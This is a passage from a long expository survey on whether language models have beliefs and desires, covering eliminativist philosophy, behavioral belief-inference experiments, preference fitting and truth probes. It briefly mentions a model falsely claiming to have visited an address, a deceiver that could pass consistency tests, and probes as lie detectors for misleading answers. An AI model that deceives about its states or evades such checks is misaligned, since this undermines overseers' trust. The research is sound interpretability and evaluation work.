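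- **Hidden storage.** A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still delete that sentence alone. A network might store statements separately in some equally unobvious way. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but thought that critics had to show it was likely.
- **Activation patterns.** "Dogs have fur" produces its own pattern in the four hidden units, and that pattern might be the belief. They replied that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the statement, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials for years without thinking about it.
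- **Dispositions.** The belief might instead be the network's lasting tendency to produce that pattern. They replied that all these tendencies depend on the same connections, so nobody could say that one was active and another idle, as common sense says of Clouseau's beliefs.

Dennett rejected the demand because everyday talk of belief need not imply anything about how the brain stores information. He found it odd to try to refute folk psychology by refuting Fodor. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, likewise defends a reading of folk psychology that the argument from networks does not undermine. The Clouseau example is the best evidence against this reply, since people do seem to care which belief led someone to a conclusion. A court may want to know whether an employer dismissed someone for lateness or for joining a union, when the employer knew about both. But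 Dennett could answer that the employer's other decisions help to settle this, such as whether late workers who had not joined the union kept their jobs.

Another possible reply draws on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who compared networks to quantum mechanics and older theories of thinking to classical mechanics. Classical mechanics is less accurate, yet engineers still rely on it, so the comparison suggests that belief talk could survive as a good approximation. Ramsey and colleagues preferred to compare beliefs to caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat was made of. Kinetic theory replaced caloric with moving molecules, and nothing in the new theory resembled the fluid.

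Language models also store facts in an overlapping way, but the argument may apply to them less strongly because researchers can now look for the separate storage that Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely. The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome suggests that the tower's location was at least partly separable from the model's other information, though less neatly than Henry's memory of his keys. Researchers can also meaningfully ask which pathway in a language model caused an answer, whether or not the pathways count as beliefs. They could not sensibly ask this kind of question about Network A. In the Michael Jordan example, they can suppress the pathway that responds to the name and check whether the one that responds to "sport" still produces an answer.

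### "It only predicts the next token"

A simpler argument, common in discussions of language models, is that a model is just a statistical algorithm that predicts the next token, so there is nothing left for beliefs to explain. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls this the architectural redundancy argument. Its premises are that the model's algorithm can fully explain its behavior, and that such an explanation makes any mental description superfluous.

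Shevlin rejects the second premise, using a distinction that David Marr introduced in his 1982 book *Vision*. Marr held that almost any complex information-processing system can be described at three levels. The computational level is what the system does and why. For the human sense of temperature, this is monitoring whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The algorithmic level is the procedure the system follows, in this case comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive receptors. The implementational level is how physical parts carry out that procedure, which here involves particular nerves in the skin, spinal cord and brain. Understanding how those nerves work does not show that people don't monitor temperature.

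Shevlin places a language model's next-token prediction at the computational level and its matrix multiplication at the algorithmic level. A psychological description could be correct alongside both. Otherwise, the redundancy argument would also count against attributing beliefs to people, because neuroscientists may one day describe the human brain completely without mentioning beliefs.

The first premise is also weaker than it sounds, because "it predicts the next token" describes the model's task but not how the model performs it. The description is equally true of a model that works out "Austin" by first identifying Texas and of one that has stored the whole sentence.

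Some mechanistic findings can still conflict with claims about belief, despite Marr's distinction between levels. Accounts at different levels can both be true, but accounts at the same level may compete, as caloric and kinetic theory did. Ramsey and colleagues relied on this when they limited their claim to networks that serve as theories of thinking. Someone who says that a model inferred "Austin" from a belief about Texas may mean only that it behaves as a rational believer would, and a description of the circuit does not compete with that claim. But they may mean that a state representing Dallas as being in Texas helped to produce the answer, and researchers who traced the circuit could find that no such state took part.

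### Shallow and deep concepts

Whether a finding about mechanisms can count against a mental description therefore depends on what the description implies about mechanisms. Shevlin calls a mental concept deep if it requires a particular kind of underlying process, and shallow if it depends mainly on what the system does. The example is aphantasia, a condition in which people report little or no mental imagery. Many of them can still judge whether two pictures show the same object from different angles, a task that other people perform with imagery. People say that they do the task without imagery, not that they have a different sort of mental image. This suggests that "mental imagery" names a way of doing the task as well as the ability to do it.

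Shevlin counts nausea, pain and emotion as deep, and belief and desire as shallow. If a language model has nothing like the bodily processes behind nausea, it does not feel sick, whatever it writes, but it could still have beliefs. On this view, the elimination claim could be right about some mental words and wrong about others.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. Shevlin largely accepts the comparison. English speakers say that airplanes fly but are reluctant to say that submarines swim, and the choice of word makes no difference to the physics. But someone who asks whether a chatbot companion understands them wants to know whether the ordinary word applies, and they would not learn that from a technical report.

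Not everyone would agree that belief is shallow. Fodor requires a believer to have an internal sentence-like structure. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that beliefs, among other things, make people uncomfortable when evidence goes against them, and language models are unlikely to feel this discomfort. Shevlin suggests that such accounts may be right about human belief while a broader category covers both people and models. Similarly, vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cell, so biologists use a definition of vision general enough to cover both, rather than one based on the vertebrate kind. Whether a broader category of belief is worth having depends on whether facts about human believers help predict models, and the comparison with vision cannot show whether they do.

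### What models say about themselves

Shevlin considers a different redundancy argument more threatening, which concerns what models say about their own mental states. Human writing is full of people describing their feelings and beliefs, so we would expect a model trained on it to write "I feel happy" whether or not it felt anything. If training already explains the sentence, we don't need a feeling to explain it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the model had the feeling as well.

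This argument is about where the sentence came from, so Marr's levels don't help here. Two causal histories can compete in a way that two descriptions of the same process do not. If a car has a scratch, for example, evidence that a branch caused it makes it less likely that a key did. The argument applies somewhat differently to people. They also learn mental words from others, but they do so while dealing with the world and with one another, so they can connect the words to their own situation.

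In one example, Anthropic had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending business in its offices. Claudius said that it had visited an address in person and that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It could do neither, and the human writing it was trained on explains why it made these statements.

The best reply is that some self-reports may carry information that training on human text does not explain. Suppose a researcher changes something inside a model and the model correctly reports the change, without having read about it in the prompt or inferred it from its own earlier output. The report would then depend on the state it describes, so an explanation that omitted the state would be incomplete. Shevlin grants that accurate introspection of this kind would be an exception. The argument also does not apply to beliefs that an observer infers from what a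 model does. If a coding agent keeps editing the wrong file, the observer can attribute a false belief about the file without asking the agent what it thinks.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street (2025) treat this kind of argument as one of two common strategies for debunking mental descriptions of models. One is to give another causal explanation for the behavior that prompted the description. The other is to point out that the behavior is fragile and fails to carry over to new cases. They conclude that both strategies count against generous claims about models' minds, but neither rules out mental states altogether. They accept attributing beliefs and desires to models provisionally, but urge much more caution about consciousness.

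### Replace, redefine or use as shorthand

Someone who accepts much of the case for eliminating mental vocabulary still has to decide how to describe models. They could replace mental words with new ones, keep the words but give them a weaker meaning, or keep the ordinary meaning but use the words only as convenient shorthand, without taking them literally.

DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, favors replacement. DeVita's complaint is that mental words imply more than anyone has found. Anthropic's researchers, for example, reported "functional emotions" in a model, meaning patterns of expression and behavior modeled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. DeVita objects that nobody has an agreed theory of human emotion, so the phrase brings an old dispute into a new field without making the model any clearer. DeVita proposes three replacements:

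- In a K-state, the counterpart of knowledge, a query selects information from what the system has stored, and the system produces the single correct answer.
- In a B-state, the counterpart of belief, the output also carries a certainty C between 0 and 1.
- In a D-state, the counterpart of desire, the system ranks the possible outputs by how well they serve some goal and gives the one at the top.

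If a model is asked what color the sky is, in a K-state it selects "blue" from the possible answers, while in a B-state it might give "blue" a high certainty and a related shade a lower one. These definitions don't imply feeling or consciousness, but they are very easy to satisfy. An electronic phone directory that returns the right number appears to be in a K-state, so the term captures little of what is distinctive about a language model. DeVita leaves it to experimenters to connect the three states to mechanisms. Until they do, a forecaster who replaces "the model believes Austin is the capital" with a statement about its B-state will make the same predictions.

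Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words more directly from models. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and want new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. In a demonstration, they added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers representing that word. One such word let users control the length of answers, and another made answers more varied. Unlike a B-state, such a word can be tested simply by putting it in a prompt and seeing whether the output changes as expected. But people already had the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstration does not show that the method can capture a concept they lack.

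In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng argue that comparing language models to humans is often useful but can narrow what researchers try. For example, a researcher who thinks of a model as a kind of person may assume that it has to reason in ordinary language, or that tests designed for people are the right way to measure it. This is a reason to be wary of the comparison even where it leads to accurate predictions.

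Chalmers takes the second option and redefines the words. He calls a system's state a quasi-belief if the system's behavior can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has a mind. DeVita calls such explanations hollow because they keep the language of psychology but don't describe the system's internal states. Shevlin's version is somewhat more informative because it treats belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how readily a state responds to evidence and how widely the system uses it in reasoning. Human beliefs already vary in this way. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet often fail to draw the obvious consequences, and some philosophers regard their state as halfway between belief and imagination. With a profile of a state along these dimensions, a forecaster would know which predictions to trust. For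 instance, if a model's state scores low on use in reasoning, the forecaster should expect the model to answer a direct question correctly but not to solve a problem that depends on the answer.

Redefining a mental term can hide the fact that the original concept has been abandoned. If someone weakens "belief" until a model qualifies, it may be unclear whether they have discovered that models have beliefs or started using the word to mean something else. Stephen Stich, who made the argument from networks with two co-authors, later doubted there was any principled way to tell. Philosophers have not agreed on how wrong a theory must be before the things it describes turn out not to exist.

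Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, develops the option of treating talk about mental states as shorthand. "Santa Claus wears a red suit" is true if it means that he does so according to a well-known story. Parent suggests that an eliminativist could likewise treat "some actions are caused by beliefs and desires" as short for "according to folk psychology, some actions are caused by beliefs and desires". The eliminativist would use the shorthand only where it is practically indispensable, and could still say elsewhere that beliefs do not exist.

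The general rules of folk psychology don't describe any particular person or chatbot, so Parent combines them with other facts. For example, the rule that winners of contests normally believe they won, and the fact that someone won, together imply that according to folk psychology this person believes they won. A programmer could do the same with the Gemini model that used the wrong software tool. From what the model did and the rule that agents use the tool they believe a project requires, the programmer could conclude, in shorthand, that "it thinks the project uses the other tool".

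The shorthand still needs an explanation of why it works. An audience can predict what a character in an improvised play will do because a real actor with real intentions is working out the part. Shevlin asks what takes the actor's place if a language model has no mental states. One answer is that the model combines patterns from human writing. Shevlin finds this plausible for base models, which drift from one voice to another, but less so for assistants that keep a stable character while they search the web, use tools and take in new information.

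An eliminativist can reply that mechanisms will explain why predictions based on mental states succeed, just as molecular motion explains why predictions based on caloric often came out right. The eliminativist then has to show which mechanisms make these predictions succeed, and where the predictions should fail. Until someone does, a programmer will write the same correction into the next prompt whether they take Gemini's mistaken belief literally or treat it as a fiction.

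## Behavioral experiments on predicting answers from an inferred belief

Researchers can measure how well belief-based predictions work without settling whether models really have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder did this by representing a model's belief about a case as one hidden number. They inferred the number from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others.

### Sixteen questions about each case

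Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. Each medical case is a short profile of a patient from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second set comes from Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. Each case is part of a game played by AI models, as one innocent player saw it, and the unknown is whether another player is a werewolf. In each social-science case, the model reads about two versions of a survey experiment and judges whether the first would produce a higher average response.

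Each model answered sixteen prompts per case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve also told the model how cautious to be, using four thresholds and three kinds of wording. With a threshold of one in five, the three wordings were roughly:

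- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20%.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.

Anyone who wants the best average result should treat these as the same decision. The prompts also make forecasting easier, because they state a goal for twelve of the thirteen decisions. The experiment therefore mainly tests belief and provides little evidence about whether models have desires of their own.

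### From a belief to a decision

A single hidden number can "predict" any set of answers if the rule for reading it is loose enough. For example, someone could write a model's thirteen decisions as the digits of a decimal, such as 0.1011001110100, and then read each decision back from its digit. That number would record the answers without measuring how likely the model considers kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder therefore restricted the link between belief and action so that a stronger belief that the patient is ill can only raise the chance that the model decides to screen.

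To predict decisions under a stated threshold, they used the formula

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where z is the model's degree of belief, τ is the threshold, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The number α is a general leaning toward acting, and the slope β measures how sharply the model responds to the gap between its belief and the threshold.

Suppose a model believes with probability z = 0.25 that a patient has kidney disease, and let α = 0 and β = 3, an invented slope. The odds of disease are then 1 to 3. A threshold of 1/3 corresponds to odds of 1 to 2, so the belief odds are two-thirds of the threshold odds. The odds of screening are (2/3)³, or 8 to 27, so the chance of screening is about 0.23. With a threshold of 1/5, the threshold odds are 1 to 4, the ratio is 4/3, and the chance rises to about 0.70. A steeper slope would push these chances toward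 0 and 1, closer to those of a model that always screens when its belief exceeds the threshold.

In their main test, Smolin and Wilder estimated a separate leaning and slope for each decision prompt from other cases. They fixed the scale of z by assuming that the probabilities a model states average out to its belief. They also tried two hidden numbers instead of one, and more flexible curves linking belief to action, but neither predicted noticeably better. If the answers had depended on two things that varied separately from case to case, such as a belief about the patient and a degree of alarm, the second number should have helped.

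### How accurate the predictions were

Smolin and Wilder predicted the thirteen decisions from the three likelihood answers, and vice versa. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, and by R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60% and 90%. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions followed the inferred belief only loosely, while the decisions of strong models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed level of belief.

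In a more demanding test, Smolin and Wilder checked whether the link between belief and action carried over to new situations. They estimated the formula from two of the three wordings and predicted decisions under the third, did the same with the three domains, or changed both wording and domain at once. For the strongest models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models became considerably harder to predict. Someone who had studied only how a strong model screens patients and judges experiments could therefore predict much of what it would do in Werewolf.

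That person would still need some of the model's answers about the player. Dennett's forecaster works out a belief from what a system is in a position to know, but in this experiment the belief is inferred from the model's own behavior. The results show that a strong model's answers about a case are consistent with each other, but not that an outsider could have worked out the belief from the patient's profile alone.

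For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder measured predictive performance by how far concordance rose above 0.5. In an invented example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability's share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. For weak models, the stated probability summarized the other answers much less well.

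The wording of a decision also affected weaker models more than stronger ones. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision about screening. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain this without any irrationality. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) sets thresholds using other kinds of payoff, including insurance. For instance, if a policy costs 100 and pays out 500 when an event happens, the threshold is 20%, and a model should buy the policy if it thinks the event is at least that likely.

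All the prompts reproduced from the kidney and Werewolf tests included an instruction to write out reasoning before answering. A strong model could have estimated a probability in writing each time and compared it with the threshold. This would make no difference to Dennett, but Fodor would want to know whether one lasting state caused all the answers or the model worked out a similar number afresh each time.

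### Beliefs that form during reasoning

If a model reaches its belief by reasoning, two conversations about the same patient might end in different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in a domain, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, then gave a probability five times after each one. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities for a case, which suggests that the belief depends on the reasoning as well as on the trained model.

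They then elicited all sixteen answers after each of twenty pieces of reasoning. Predictions were generally more accurate, sometimes much more so, when the evidence about the belief came from answers given after the same piece of reasoning. Evidence from answers given after a different piece still helped. This somewhat supports Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation creates its own agent, but these agents seem to begin with much in common. A forecaster should ask for the model's probability in the conversation where the decision will be made, after the model has reasoned.

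### Probabilities that do not fit together

Other researchers have tested whether models' probabilities follow the rules of probability, and have found many violations. One rule, Bayes' theorem, determines how far new evidence should change a probability. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of diabetes and is then given a test result that it rates as three times as likely in people with diabetes as in people without it. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

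Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, ran a test like this with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements, asked how likely the patient was to have diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without the disease, to calculate what the second answer should have been. The second answer typically differed from the calculated one by about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, and by about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the true diagnosis less well than the first.

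These models had to answer with a single letter, whereas Smolin and Wilder let theirs reason first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) suggests that this difference matters, since models without reasoning failed to update accurately even on simple problems. It also found that probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules of probability, while those that stronger models gave within one conversation were mostly coherent. Reasoning and shared context may therefore explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Capability may also explain part of it, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that among models with no post-training, larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with the theorem.

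Random variation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the incoherence. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model the same question five times and averaging the answers reduced its incoherence only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Changing the prompt had more effect. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, which a person may accept if their probabilities contradict one another.) A method that treats each answer as a noisy reading of one belief would therefore miss some stable differences between prompts, unless it estimated each prompt's effect separately, as Smolin and Wilder did in their main test.

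*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from Bayes' theorem. Some came close to it, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often produced better results on the final task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' picture of the world is partly wrong, so exact reasoning from it carries the errors forward. A forecaster who assumed that a model followed Bayes' theorem exactly would mispredict the answers of a model that was doing well by using a rule of thumb.

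### Stated confidence and action

Smolin and Wilder's results matter most for predicting what a model will do, but earlier experiments were less encouraging here too. Pal and colleagues asked models to estimate the likelihood of future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's odds and asked them to bet. Each model bet on the side favored by its stated belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin toss, so they understood the task in simple cases.

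The market's odds are evidence, so seeing them may have changed the model's estimate. That could explain small bets much more easily than bets on the wrong side. If a model's estimate is 40% and the market's is 60%, moving partway toward the market would give perhaps 50%, which is still below the market's 60%, so the model should still bet against the event.

Pal and colleagues found closer agreement when a user told a model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should give up its uncertain answers more readily than its confident ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Some results were much worse, including one set of factual questions on which Llama was more likely to abandon an answer the more confident it was, by one measure of confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found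 that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but then acted as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty was severe.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed two tests for whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a model's decisions. Wilder is also one of the authors. The tests do not require the researcher to know the model's goals:

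- **Sufficiency.** The stated probability should contain everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease more often in the group where it is actually more common. The model's decisions then draw on information that its stated probability leaves out.
- **Monotonicity.** As the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

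Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four medical tasks and four setups (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout). All sixteen combinations failed the sufficiency test, to varying degrees. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama, but by 5% or 6% for the others. Nine combinations clearly passed the monotonicity test, six gave results compatible with a weaker version of the requirement, and one clearly failed.

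A model can pass both tests without holding the belief. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as a failure to refute the model's report, and note that a sophisticated enough deceiver could also pass. They also found that obeying the rules of probability and acting on stated probabilities are partly separate abilities. One such rule is that a patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks for smokers and nonsmokers, weighted by how likely the patient is to smoke. Models broke rules like this even when their decisions matched their stated probabilities fairly well. This helps reconcile the studies, since a forecaster can use a model's stated 30% to predict whether it will order a test even if the model's probabilities are inconsistent with one another.

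Smolin and Wilder ran a similar sufficiency check using the belief inferred from all sixteen answers. For their most capable models, the average relative violation was below 5%. But the sixteen answers included the decision being tested, which made the check somewhat easier to pass.

### Longer interactions and missing rivals

Smolin and Wilder tested single decisions, but software agents act many times and learn something after each step. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models updated their beliefs almost correctly early in an interaction but got worse as it continued. *BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026) tested seven models that received evidence over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden facts behind the evidence, but often no better at using those facts to predict what would happen. An inferred belief might therefore predict an agent's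 early actions well but its later actions poorly.

The sixteen answers also provide no direct evidence of the computation that produced them, and Smolin and Wilder did not examine activations, where other researchers have looked for truth directions. Their results therefore support the vindication claim only for people who, like Dennett, define belief by its predictive success.

The results do not refute the elimination claim either, because no forecaster in the experiments used a probe or a circuit. An inferred belief that accounts for 80% of the variation in a model's answers is clearly useful, but a mechanistic method might account for more or less of it on the same cases. Only a direct comparison could show which.

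### Testing for stable desires

When a prompt does not supply a goal, a forecaster needs to know what the model prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, meaning a number for how much the model values it. Under their formula, the chance that a model prefers x to y is

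Pr(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x is worth one unit more than y and both values of σ are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities predict something beyond the original choices, though up to 40% of these predictions were wrong.

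Their most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently by country, and would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison for the same eleven countries with a five-point scale that included "no preference". GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. Without that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

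Khan and colleagues conclude that the preference came largely from how the question was asked. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright, and they consider the pattern of forced choices more revealing. Both readings fit the data, because a person with no real preference between two identical cups may still usually take the one on the right, and a person with a real prejudice may deny it. A different task, such as dividing a relief budget among the countries, would help show which result better predicts what GPT-4o does.

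Other survey questions have the same problem. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), variation caused by the survey method exceeded the differences between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. A forecaster who relied on one survey could easily mistake an effect of its wording for one of the model's values.

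In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of profiles. The choices followed systematic priorities that the models could only partly report. Asking a model about its priorities may therefore work less well than asking a strong model how likely something is.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether fitted preferences extend to new options. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. One set ran from a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the most intense happiness of a person's life. When models compared versions from the same set directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The researchers then had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers ten minutes of ordinary happiness to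 saving an alligator should also prefer ten minutes of greater happiness. But as the happiness increased, one model twice became less likely to choose it over saving the alligator.

Across sixteen model setups, the chance of choosing the improving outcome rose or held steady at every step in only 59.5% of comparisons. This standard is strict, because a single dip across six steps counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently, a rate of about 8% per step would produce that score. An option's quality still predicted held-out choices with an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.66 when Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the quality levels.

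Ajayi and colleagues, unlike Mazeika and colleagues, found no steady improvement with model size. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, reasoning helped more than size, raising the smallest model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%, while the full-size model scored 41.3% without reasoning. Scores also varied widely by subject. With reasoning, models averaged 89% on outcomes about saving lives and species but only 39% on personal freedom, so a forecaster who had tested a model's preferences on one subject would have little reason to trust them on another.

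## Probing experiments on internal markers of truth

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's belief from its answers. A researcher with access to the model's activations can instead look for the belief there, while the model is processing a sentence. If a model internally marked sentences as true or false and relied on those marks when answering, the marks would be close to the kind of inner state Fodor had in mind. A forecaster could also use them to learn what the model takes to be true when its answers are misleading.

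### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, a researcher starts with statements labeled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". The model processes each statement, and the researcher saves the activation h for the last token at one layer. The probe receives only this activation, computes w·h + b, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to push this number toward 1 for true statements and toward 0 for false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements, preferably about a different subject, since a probe trained and tested only on cities may have learned something specific to cities.

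Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented model with only two is enough to show how a probe can go wrong. The first number is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the statement mentions things that belong together, such as Paris and France, and −2 if it doesn't. Adding "not" to the statement doesn't change the second number.

A simple way to choose w is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. If the researcher trains only on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", then w = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). With b = 0, a positive total means "true".

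| Statement | Label | Activation | Total | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 10 | True |
| Paris is in Spain | False | (−1, −2) | −10 | False |
| Paris is not in Spain | True | (1, −2) | −6 | False |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 6 | True |

The probe is right about both affirmative statements and wrong about both negated ones. The first number alone is enough to tell true statements from false ones, but in the training statements the second number always agreed with it and was larger. If the researcher trains on all four statements, the averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so w is (2, 0) and the probe makes no mistakes.

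### Probes that fail on "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Their probes were small neural networks, which can pick up more complicated patterns than a linear probe. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained the probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, using activations from five layers of two models. The probes were fairly accurate even on the subject left out of training, which suggested that the probes had found a general marker of truth.

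In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the subject and layer. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On scientific facts, accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41%. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so these probes probably got many negated statements backward, as in the invented example.

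Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data only raised accuracy on negated facts to between 53% and 60%. Either these layers contained no clean marker of truth, or the probes needed more varied examples to detect one.

Levinstein and Herrmann also gave a reason to expect such failures. Researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, and for those statements truth coincides with many other properties. A probe could do well by detecting whether a statement is true and easy to verify online, or whether most Westerners believe it. If some labels are wrong, such a probe might even score better than one that detects truth. For example, one dataset included the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. Researchers cannot safely label the statements people would most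 like to check, such as the claim that a higher minimum wage causes unemployment.

### Consistency instead of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues had already tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. Exactly one of the two should be true, so they looked for a direction in activation space that treated them as opposites. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe to minimize

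(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over all the pairs, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements. The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from simply giving 0.5 to everything.

The probe's accuracy was often above 80%, and slightly higher than the accuracy of the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent the right answer while giving the wrong one. But accuracy was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as ChatGPT. The method is also a poor guide to how strongly a model believes something. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the probe toward extreme probabilities however confident the model is.

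Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to plain statements and their negations, and accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. The probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly without finding truth. The probe at the last layer, for instance, had learned to detect negation, giving statements without a negation an average score of 0.97 and those with one an average of 0.04.

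Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations for each half of the pairs to remove the difference in wording, but this failed on these statements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, as Farquhar and colleagues had pointed out, that even if rescaling removes the difference in wording, the next most prominent difference may not be the model's knowledge. High accuracy would not show that a probe had found that knowledge either. The forum essay *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* points out that even random linear probes can be fairly accurate, so many different directions must separate true from false answers reasonably well.

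Levinstein and Herrmann showed that this kind of consistency cannot single out truth. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1. The same holds if "commonly believed" is replaced with any other property.

### One truth direction or two

Later in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that sufficiently large models have a linear truth direction. As Friedman and Duede summarize the evidence, linear probes trained on one dataset also worked on others, and changing the activations could make a model treat a true statement as false or the reverse. But the best direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the best one for negated statements. Marks and Tegmark considered the possibility that models represent the truth of each type of statement separately, without a unified truth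 feature. They also found that probes worked better at later layers for more complex sentences, which makes sense if a model has to evaluate "A" and "B" before it can evaluate "A and B".

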